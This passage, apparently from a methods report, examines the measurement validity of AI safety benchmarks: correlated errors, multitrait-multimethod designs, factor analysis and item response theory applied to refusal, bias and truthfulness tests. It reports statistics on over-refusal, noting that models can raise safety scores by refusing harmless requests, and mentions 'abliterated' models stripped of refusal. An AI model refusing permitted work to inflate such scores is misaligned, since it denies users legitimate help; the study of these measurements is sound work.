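Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the safety and capability scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The true correlation contributes 0.50 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 to the observed correlation, and the correlated errors contribute 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.3) = 0.173. The observed correlation is therefore 0.497, almost exactly the true value. An evaluator who knows both reliabilities but assumes independent errors would divide 0.497 by √(0.6 × 0.7) and get 0.77. Capability would then seem to account for 59% of the variance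 in true safety scores, when it accounts for 25%.

Saccenti and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice. However, in a review of organisational research, Lance and colleagues (2010) found that attenuation almost completely offset the inflation from shared measurement methods. This was the overall pattern in one field, and the balance may differ for AI benchmarks, but it is a reason not to assume that an uncorrected correlation is too low.

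The direction of the bias depends on the signs of both correlations. The table keeps the reliabilities at 0.6 and 0.7.

| True correlation | Error correlation | Observed correlation | After the standard correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| −0.50 | +0.5 | −0.15 | −0.23 |

Errors can correlate negatively when caution raises scores on one test and lowers them on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge. If one wording of a prompt makes a model unusually cautious, its score on a refusal test could rise while its accuracy falls.

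### Where shared errors come from

| What the two scores share | How both can go wrong together | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model happens to know more of these questions than of similar ones | Separate questions for each score |
| Run | A server fault spoils many answers in one session | Separate runs |
| Answer format | The scoring program cannot read a model's style of answering | Several formats |
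| Judge | The judge likes one model's writing style | Different judges for the two scores |
| Prompt template | The instructions suit some models better than others | Several wordings |
| Leaked questions | A model saw both tests during training | New, unpublished questions |

The first two kinds of error change with a new run or a new set of questions. The others stay the same when the benchmark is simply rerun, so a reliability estimate based on reruns includes them in the true score, even when the claim is about truthfulness in general rather than one answer format.

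Format errors can be large. The instructions for bAbI, one test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, required a single-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model had to ignore the instructions to get those questions right, and 47 models scored zero on them.

Averaging many capability benchmarks does not remove an error that they all share. Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks have a mean correlation of 0.675 with each other. Suppose that 0.10 of this comes from a common format. General capability then makes up 82% of the variance in the average of the 12, format makes up 14%, and factors specific to single benchmarks make up 4%. The earlier reliability estimate of 0.96 includes the format part in the true score. If the same format also makes up 10% of the variance in a safety score, it adds √(0.10 × 0.14), or 0.12, to the correlation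 between the safety score and the capability average.

Scores can share errors even when they have a strong first principal component. When Saccenti and colleagues added errors to simulated data, including some common to all the variables, every variable contributed about equally to the first component, and that component explained a larger share of the variance.

### Calibration and accuracy from the same answers

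Two scores computed from the same answers can correlate because of their formulas, because the same chance errors affect both, or because what they measure is really connected. All three may contribute to the MMLU results of Ren and colleagues, where accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score but only 20.1% with calibration error.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model always has confidence c and gets a share a of the questions right, then

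Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − (2c − 1)a

At any fixed confidence above one half, the Brier score improves as accuracy rises. A model that is right 50% of the time with 60% confidence is overconfident by 10 points and has a Brier score of 0.26. A model that is right 90% of the time with 75% confidence is underconfident by 15 points but has a better Brier score, 0.11.

The formula also implies that, with confidence fixed, each lucky guess raises accuracy and improves the Brier score in exact proportion, so the errors in the two scores correlate perfectly. If luck made up 20% of the variance in both scores, it would add 0.20 to their correlation. On MMLU, luck with the questions matters very little because the test has about 14,000 of them, which gives a standard error of around 0.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the 95.5% correlation therefore comes from the Brier score's dependence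 on accuracy, and using separate questions for the two scores would barely lower it.

The 20.1% could mean that calibration error measures something distinct, or that its estimates are unreliable. To estimate calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence. They square the gaps, so gaps due to chance add up instead of cancelling. With 15 equal-sized groups, the typical gap due to chance is at most 1.6 percentage points on 14,000 questions but up to 5.6 on 1,200.

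On MMLU, this source of noise seems too small to explain the low correlation. To reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.20, the reliability of calibration error would have to be as low as about 0.06. Calibration error is therefore probably at least partly distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast among image classifiers, where the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The small number of language models is a greater concern. With 26 models, the interval around 20.1% runs from about −20% to 55%. Different prompts or ways of extracting a model's confidence could also add noise. A useful check would be to calculate calibration error on each random half of the questions and correlate it with accuracy on the other half.

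### Separating traits from methods

Adding questions or runs cannot reveal an error that comes from the method itself. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested that measuring different things by the same method makes them look more closely related than they are, as Spector explains in *Method Variance*. To detect such errors, they proposed the *multitrait-multimethod design*, which measures each of several traits by each of several methods and compares the correlations.

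In an invented example, evaluators measure two traits, reasoning and refusal of harmful requests, each with both multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions graded by a judge. The trait accounts for 50% of the variance in every score, the method for 30% and noise for 20%. The true correlation between the traits is 0.5, and the effects of the two methods are unrelated.

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
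|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.50 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Campbell and Fiske called agreement between different measures of the same trait convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires this agreement to be stronger than the agreement between measures of different traits. These tests fail that requirement because measures of different traits correlate at 0.55, while measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.50. Rerunning the tests would give a reliability of 0.80. Correcting for that reliability, which is called disattenuation, would raise the 0.55 to 0.69, even further from the true correlation of 0.50.

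The correlation between different traits measured by different methods is 0.25, and the correlation between different measures of the same trait is 0.50. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.50, the true correlation between the traits. This is Spearman's original correction, with a second method in place of a second run. It works here because the methods measure each trait equally well and their effects are unrelated. *Measuring Method Effects* argues that interchangeable methods need different research designs and statistical models from methods that differ in kind. Several competent judges may be interchangeable, but multiple-choice and open questions probably are not.

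The 30% in this example is higher than the 18% that Lance and colleagues estimated for organisational research. Social scientists also disagree about whether method effects are a serious problem, according to *Sources of method bias in social science research* (2012).

An early application to language models, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), measured five personality traits with two questionnaires. For discriminant validity, it required the two measures of a trait to correlate with each other more strongly than with measures of other traits, by more than 0.40 on average. Both questionnaires used rating scales, so the design could not separate a model's personality from its habits in using such scales.

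### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied a looser version of the design to 53 chat models. The researchers collected 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks and grouped them by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which models' scores differed too little and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format, leaving 48.

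The mean correlation between benchmarks for the same capability concept was 0.29 higher than between benchmarks for the same safety concept. Old, weak models did not cause this gap, which was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Noise probably explains only part of this disagreement. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and most benchmarks had hundreds of questions, so differences between models should usually exceed chance error. The researchers also point out that safety concepts can have several legitimate meanings. Two bias tests may disagree because they measure different kinds of bias.

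Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference, ignoring the signs of the correlations, was only 0.04. Unequal noise alone could produce a difference that large. Suppose a safety benchmark with a reliability of 0.85 has a true correlation of 0.40 with every other test. If capability tests have a reliability of 0.95 and other safety tests 0.75, the observed correlations would be 0.36 and 0.32.

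#### Do two benchmarks need two traits?

The researchers also examined answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two item response models, which infer underlying traits from right and wrong answers. One model used a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate trait for each. They measured how well each model predicted held-back answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

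| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour (reversed) and capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether models refuse harmless requests (mean correlation −0.42), so it makes sense that these pairs need separate traits. In contrast, a single trait fits an ethics test and a capability test about as well as it fits two capability tests. This supports Ren and colleagues' finding that the ETHICS benchmark mostly tracks capability.

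A small gain from treating traits separately does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. Each trait is estimated from fewer answers, and the extra noise can hide a small real difference. The study's narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.0319 to 0.0326 for safety concepts, come from resampling questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

The two analyses sometimes give different results. Total scores on the bias test CALM and the reasoning test EntityMatching had a correlation of 0.57, but using separate traits instead of a single one improved the AUC for predicting individual answers by 0.063. Total scores can therefore rise and fall together even when a single trait predicts individual answers poorly.

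#### Format or concept?

The clearest method effect appeared among the bias tests. Scores for different kinds of bias on one benchmark, such as gender and race on BBQ, correlated far more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the mean correlations. If "gender bias" were a single trait that each benchmark measured well, gender scores from different benchmarks should have correlated more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark.

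The researchers then tested whether a shared concept or a shared answer format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate. When they used three formats (multiple choice, open answers with exact matching, and open answers with a judge), the regression coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

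The comparison does not show that judges cause most of the similarity, because a judge scored almost all of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The effect of using a judge is therefore hard to separate from the effect of measuring refusal. The one multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, as expected if format affects scores, but choosing the safer of two answers may also require a different skill from refusing a request. Replacing the judge on four benchmarks left the contrast unchanged at 0.58. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the cause on those four, but format and concept still overlap.

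#### BBQ accuracy

BBQ accuracy is the only bias benchmark that developers reported for some recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ item, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

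Many of the reasoning tests are also multiple choice, so format may account for part of the 0.15. But independent evidence supports the conclusion. The accuracy score averages ambiguous questions like this one with questions whose text gives the answer, and Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 76.8% for the second kind.

### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Existing benchmarks rarely separate a test's content from its scoring. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two for five benchmarks of harmful requests. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer (the judge, its instructions and its scale) and applied the 25 combinations to 13 open models. Three of the models were "abliterated", meaning they had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse.

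Results depended heavily on the scorer. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked about 12%. A model's unsafe rate typically varied with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. However, the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

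Much of this variation probably reflects how strict each scorer is overall, which does not affect a correlation across models, so the rankings are more informative. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. One model tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions. These results exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it marked almost everything as unsafe. All the scorers graded the same response to each prompt, so they shared any chance variation in the responses. They would probably have agreed somewhat less if each had graded responses from an independent run.

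Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran a multitrait-multimethod analysis with harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. A category passed if its scores correlated more strongly across benchmarks than scores for different categories correlated within a single benchmark. Four of the ten categories passed, none by more than 0.03. The table shows six of the ten.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
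|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

With 13 models, a 0.03 margin between passing and failing means very little. The abliterated models also comply with many kinds of harmful request, which makes every category look similar. If the true scores for fraud and malware are almost perfectly correlated, even a small method effect is enough to cause a failure.

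The gaps of about 0.33 to 0.40 in the last three rows are harder to dismiss. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the benchmarks may define these harms differently. When they read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, they found many borderline cases, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions.

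A benchmark's correlation with capability could also depend on what its scorer counts as harmful. If the scorer counts only specific and convincing responses, as AgentHarm's may, less capable models get better safety scores. Penalising any attempt to comply with a harmful request would remove this advantage.

### Removing shared errors and testing what remains

Evaluators can use separate runs to directly estimate the error that two scores share within a run. In this section's first example, the safety and capability scores had a correlation of 0.50 when their errors were linked. If the link came entirely from using the same run, correlating safety scores from run 1 with capability scores from run 2 would give 0.32. The difference of about 0.17 is the shared-error term, and dividing 0.32 by √0.42 recovers the true correlation of 0.50. The same approach works with two halves of the questions.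 An evaluator who calculates a safety measure from MMLU answers should also leave MMLU out of the capability score.

A crossed design is better for judges, prompts and formats, because the evaluator can correlate safety and capability scores that share no judge, template or format. Averaging over several scorers also helps if their preferences are unrelated. Neither method removes an error common to all the scorers or the effect of leaked questions. Brannick, Chan and colleagues concluded in a panel discussion, *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It*, that most remedies help somewhat but none prevents faulty inferences.

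When new measurements are impossible, an evaluator can try a range of error correlations. Rearranging the formula gives

true correlation = (observed correlation − error correlation × √((1 − safety reliability) × (1 − capability reliability))) / √(safety reliability × capability reliability)

The table applies this formula to three published rank correlations, for which it is only approximate. The calculations use an assumed safety reliability of 0.80. The second TruthfulQA row uses the capability reliability of 0.82 from the format example.

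| Benchmark | Capability reliability | Error correlation 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Sycophancy | 0.96 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.81 | −0.86 |

If the capability score has a reliability of 0.96, even perfectly correlated errors change the results only moderately, because the capability score contains little error. TruthfulQA still tracks capability closely, and CrowS-Pairs still does not. The range is wider if the reliability is 0.82, where capability could explain all of the variance in true TruthfulQA scores or only about 60% of it, depending on how much error the two scores share.

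## Models that estimate noise and underlying traits together

In the corrections from the previous sections, a researcher first estimates how noisy the scores are, then adjusts a correlation or a slope. A latent variable model does both at once. It treats every score as the result of an unobserved trait plus error, and it estimates the correlation between traits from the whole table of scores.

### Principal components and factor analysis

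Ren and colleagues' capability score comes from principal component analysis, which makes no allowance for error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows this by comparing it with factor analysis, the simplest latent variable model. Factor analysis assumes that

scores = loadings × traits + error

where a loading is the strength of the link between a trait and a benchmark. Principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with the error set to zero. Anything peculiar to one benchmark, including its noise, therefore ends up in the components.

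The first principal component includes some variance that the benchmarks do not share, and it includes more when there are fewer benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate at r with one another, a single factor accounts for a share r of their variance, but the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With the mean correlation of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found, the factor accounts for 67.5% of the variance, while the component accounts for 70.2% with 12 benchmarks and 78.3% with three.

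Factor analysis still estimates each AI model's capability score from noisy results, so the correlation between these factor scores and safety scores is still attenuated. If all the loadings are equal, factor scores rank the AI models exactly as a plain average would. To avoid attenuation, researchers have to estimate the correlation between the traits inside the statistical model.

### A model with two traits

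Let C be the capability trait and S the safety trait, both with a variance of 1, and let φ be the correlation between them. With standardised scores, the model is

capability benchmark j = g(j) × C + error

safety benchmark k = h(k) × S + error

where g and h are loadings. A squared loading is the benchmark's reliability as a measure of its trait. If the errors are unrelated to the traits and to each other, the model implies that

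- two capability benchmarks correlate at g₁ × g₂
- two safety benchmarks correlate at h₁ × h₂
- a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark correlate at g × φ × h

Suppose that two capability benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, two safety benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and φ is 0.7. A researcher would then observe these correlations, apart from chance:

| | Capability 2 | Safety 1 | Safety 2 |
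|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Capability 2 | | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Safety 1 | | | 0.48 |

None of the four correlations between safety and capability is above 0.50, but together the six numbers reveal the true value:

φ² = (0.50 × 0.34) / (0.72 × 0.48) = 0.49

This is Spearman's correction with different benchmarks in place of repeated runs, but now the model can be checked against the data. There are six correlations and only five unknowns, so the model implies that 0.50 × 0.34 should equal 0.38 × 0.45. If the first capability benchmark and the first safety benchmark shared an answer format that added 0.10 to their correlation, the products would be 0.20 and 0.17. The researcher could then let the errors of those two benchmarks correlate and estimate φ from the other pairs. More benchmarks allow more such checks, and software estimates the loadings and φ that best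 reproduce the whole table.

The meaning of S depends on which safety measurements are used to estimate it. If they are random halves of TruthfulQA, S is everything that TruthfulQA measures, including any factual knowledge it rewards. If they are TruthfulQA and another truthfulness test, S is only what the two tests have in common, and the rest becomes part of the error. With only one safety score, the model cannot separate noise from variance in safety that is distinct from capability.

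When the two-trait factor model is correct, its advantage over ordinary disattenuation depends on how much the questions differ in quality. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, simulated questionnaires with 250 respondents and true correlations of 0.70 and 0.90. When the questions were equally good and the true correlation was 0.70, both methods averaged 0.70 and varied by the same amount from sample to sample. When the questions differed greatly in quality, the factor model still averaged 0.70 and 0.90, but correcting with Cronbach's alpha gave 0.77 and 0.99, because alpha underestimates reliability when loadings differ and the correction therefore goes too far.

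The factor model usually assumes that each measurement depends on one trait, but scores on a safety question can also depend directly on capability. In the same simulations, the estimate for a true correlation of 0.70 rose to 0.82 when one question in three for the second trait also depended on the first and the model omitted this link. With two such questions in three, it rose to 0.89. Adding the missing links brought the average estimate back to about 0.70 but widened the intervals. This correction requires some safety questions that do not depend directly on capability. If all of them do, in proportion to their loadings on the safety trait, the scores look exactly as they would if the safety trait itself were correlated with capability.

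### Testing whether two traits are one

Rönkkö and Cho define two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things. To test this, a researcher can fit the two-trait model twice, once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 1. Fixing φ never improves the fit and usually worsens it. If it raises the chi-square, a measure of misfit, by more than 3.84, the researcher can reject a correlation of 1 at the 5% level.

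With thousands of observations, this test would reject a correlation of 1 even if the true correlation were 0.98, and few people would call two traits that closely correlated distinct. Rönkkö and Cho therefore recommend choosing a lower cut-off, such as 0.9, and testing whether the correlation is below that. An equivalent method is to check whether the confidence interval for φ lies entirely below the cut-off.

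With few observations, the tests often fail to detect a real difference. The table gives the share of Rönkkö and Cho's simulations in which this happened. "Strong" questions all had loadings of 0.8, and "uneven" ones had loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The last column averages over several sets of loadings.

| Respondents | True correlation 0.9, test of "equal to 1", strong questions | Same test, uneven questions | True correlation 0.8, test of "at least 0.9" |
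|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 33% | 63% |
| 100 | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 12% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 7% |

The smallest sample is about twice the size of Ren and colleagues' pool. A researcher who tested 26 AI models and could not reject a correlation of 1 would have learnt very little.

Noise has the opposite effect here from before, because it makes a correlation of 1 harder to reject. Anyone who treats a failure to reject as proof that the two traits are identical is then more likely to conclude that a benchmark is a capability test. Showing that two traits are practically the same requires an interval for their correlation that lies entirely above some high value. Even without measurement error, an observed correlation of 0.95 among 26 AI models has an interval from 0.89 to 0.98, so it could not show that the true correlation is above 0.9.

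Correlation alone does not show whether two concepts are distinct. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population even though they are different things with different causes. In their opposite example, one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45 because one of them reads zero at any given temperature. Similarly, an easy refusal test may separate only the weakest AI models and a hard jailbreak test only the strongest, so the two correlate weakly even if they measure the same tendency.

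### Item response theory

Item response theory deals with this problem by modelling each answer instead of each total score. Its common two-parameter version gives the probability that AI model m responds safely to item j as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(j) × (θ(m) − b(j))))

Here θ is the AI model's position on the trait. The difficulty b is the position at which a safe response has a 50% probability, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. For an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, the probability is 12% at θ = 0, 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities are 38%, 50% and 62%, so a single answer provides much less information about θ.

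Separating difficulty from the trait matters because pass-or-fail answers can correlate weakly for the same reason as the thermometers. Suppose half of the AI models pass a hard item and 90% pass an easy one, including every model that passed the hard one. The two items rank the models consistently, but their correlation is only 0.33. Differences in difficulty can then appear as additional traits in a factor analysis. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that their measure of the number of dimensions, calculated from pass-or-fail data, was about twice as high as a version that allows for this effect.

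The formula also gives the noise for each AI model separately. Each item contributes a² × P × (1 − P) of information, and the standard error of θ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 items whose discrimination is 1 and whose difficulty matches the AI model, the standard error is 0.20. If the AI model is 4 units above every item's difficulty, it responds safely 98% of the time and the standard error is 0.75. If true positions have a standard deviation of 1, these errors correspond to reliabilities of about 0.96 and 0.64.

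Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model separately to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%, but their estimated positions ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as extra resolution near the ceiling. Some of it is real, since scores of 95.7% and 99.9% on 1,000 items correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure. But the new scale also magnifies the noise near the ceiling, and the order of AI models with one, two or three failures is still largely due to chance. On all six benchmarks, the estimated positions had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the ordinary scores, so using them instead would hardly change a capabilities correlation.

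### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 AI models with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight estimated positions, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%.

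| Factor | Benchmarks | What graded the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | string matching |

The clearest result is that AI models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. An AI model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything. Averaging the three scores as if higher were always safer also cancels out much of what the tests measure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the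 OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with the other two, the mean correlation among the three tests rose from −0.18 to 0.78.

The third factor is much less certain. One version of parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, supported three factors, but another supported two. When the traits were fitted directly to all the individual responses, one criterion favoured two traits, but predictions for held-out AI models kept improving, by less and less, up to four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

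The scoring method may explain part of the third factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a response. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so one would expect it to fall under the same factor as HarmBench. If some AI models refuse in words that the matching misses, they lose points on both string-matched tests, and the shared error looks like a trait. Scoring the same responses with a language model would test this.

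Noise within each benchmark is a smaller concern. The benchmarks have 200 to 1,318 items each, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that any remaining noise makes their factor correlations conservative. Independent noise should mainly lower the loadings, because the factor analysis separates it from the factors. However, they collected only one response per item and used one grading method per benchmark, so they cannot identify persistent grading errors as noise.

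### One score for HarmBench

In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* whether a single refusal benchmark measures just one trait. They started with the four datasets in HELM Safety that could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, left enough variation to analyse. The HarmBench data covered 81 AI models and 398 usable items.

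Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted different models to the rest and compared how well they predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what actually happened. The last column converts log-loss into a typical probability for the actual outcome.

| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
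|---|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, free loadings | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, for plain, contextual and copyright items | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, for HarmBench's harm categories | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row understates how well a one-trait model can predict. A simpler one-trait model does far better, so the 0.470 must partly reflect a poor fit of the version in that row. The three-trait model still predicted better than the best one-trait model on all five random splits of the responses, but by a modest margin.

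Much of the margin comes from the copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics or passages from books. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether an AI model reproduces a text depends largely on whether it memorised it. The copyright trait correlated at only 0.45 with the trait for plain requests and 0.60 with the trait for requests placed in a longer context, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. Without the copyright items, using two traits instead of one lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from 75% to 76%. These results are good evidence that HarmBench mixes memorisation with refusal, but only weak evidence that refusal itself has two parts.

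Mixing traits in one score can also create misleading differences between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores, 13 items had significantly different pass rates. Matching the models on separate scores for the three kinds of item reduced that number to one. But the separate scores are based on the same items, so matching on them may have hidden real differences between the developers.

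### Several safety traits, but no capability trait

Neither study shows that a safety trait is distinct from capability, because neither includes a capability trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' truthfulness factor rests partly on TruthfulQA, which correlated at 0.81 with capability in Ren and colleagues' older pool, so the factor could mostly reflect capability. Memorising copyrighted text could also mostly reflect capability, because it may depend on an AI model's size.

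The results do limit how much of this is possible. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, and two uncorrelated traits cannot both correlate strongly with capability, because the squares of their correlations with it can add up to at most 1. If truthfulness correlated with capability at 0.9, refusal strictness could correlate with capability at no more than about 0.45. If the estimate of 0.01 is about right, at least one of the two traits must therefore differ substantially from capability, but the study's results don't show which.

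Wang and colleagues analysed capability and safety scores together in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of 18 AI models, MMLU, GPQA, R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent fell on one side of the first component and AgentHarm on the other. The component explained 48.7% of the variance, or 40.8% when they used ranks instead of scores. Parallel analysis of the ranks supported retaining no factors, and they concluded that they could not infer a latent safety trait. With so few models, failing to detect a factor is not evidence that safety traits don't exist.

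The item-level comparisons in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* paired safety with capability, but they do not give the correlation between the two traits. A larger study could estimate φ by adding responses from a dozen capability benchmarks to a table like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' and including at least two measurements of each safety trait.

### A capability factor that stands in for size

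Kearns examined what the capability trait consists of, using the scores of 4,395 open AI models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The data included no safety benchmarks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the variance in that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for model size rather than a real general ability.

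His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

trait k = w(k) × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score on subtask i = sum of loading(i,k) × trait k + error

The transformation allows for guessing and stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling, much as item response theory does. With this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so there was no longer a dominant factor.

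That seems to result from the transformation, not from size. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity but made the absolute fit slightly worse. The claim that the general factor merely stands in for size is also too strong, since size left about half of the factor's variance unexplained.

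Kearns then compared his traits with principal components as predictors of a subtask left out of the analysis. The average squared error on the best-performing AI models was 1.16 with his method and 1.47 with principal components, as one would expect if the components had captured noise. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask, on sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of it.

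Researchers could add size to a two-trait model of safety and capability in the same way. The correlation between what remains of the two traits after accounting for size would then show whether safety and capability go together among AI models of equal size. That would help someone choosing between such models. It would not answer Ren and colleagues' question of whether safety scores rise by themselves as AI models grow, because it removes the effect of size. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale because it ignores the amount and quality of training data. Some of the effect of scale would therefore remain in both traits.

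### When the statistical model is wrong

Safety benchmarks have far more items than there are AI models to answer them, whereas tests for people usually have many more test-takers than items. SafetyBench, for example, has 11,435 items, and Spagliardi and colleagues had results for 29 AI models, so they had only 29 responses from which to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. To measure how unstable such estimates can be, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most in one half, and estimated the same items again in the other. The items' discrimination in the second half was only 38% of the first estimate. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 76%.

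Related AI models are a further problem because standard item response models treat every test-taker as independent. Of the 81 AI models Stewart and colleagues studied, 21 are from OpenAI and 11 are from Anthropic. Their test also held out individual responses rather than whole AI models, so the small differences between random splits do not show how much the result might change with other AI models.

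The estimated traits can change with the set of models analyzed. Sha and Zhao found that MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, correlated at about +0.50 among 4,576 AI models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size. A factor analysis of all 4,576 models would probably place the two tests on one trait, while an analysis of the smaller group would treat them as opposed.

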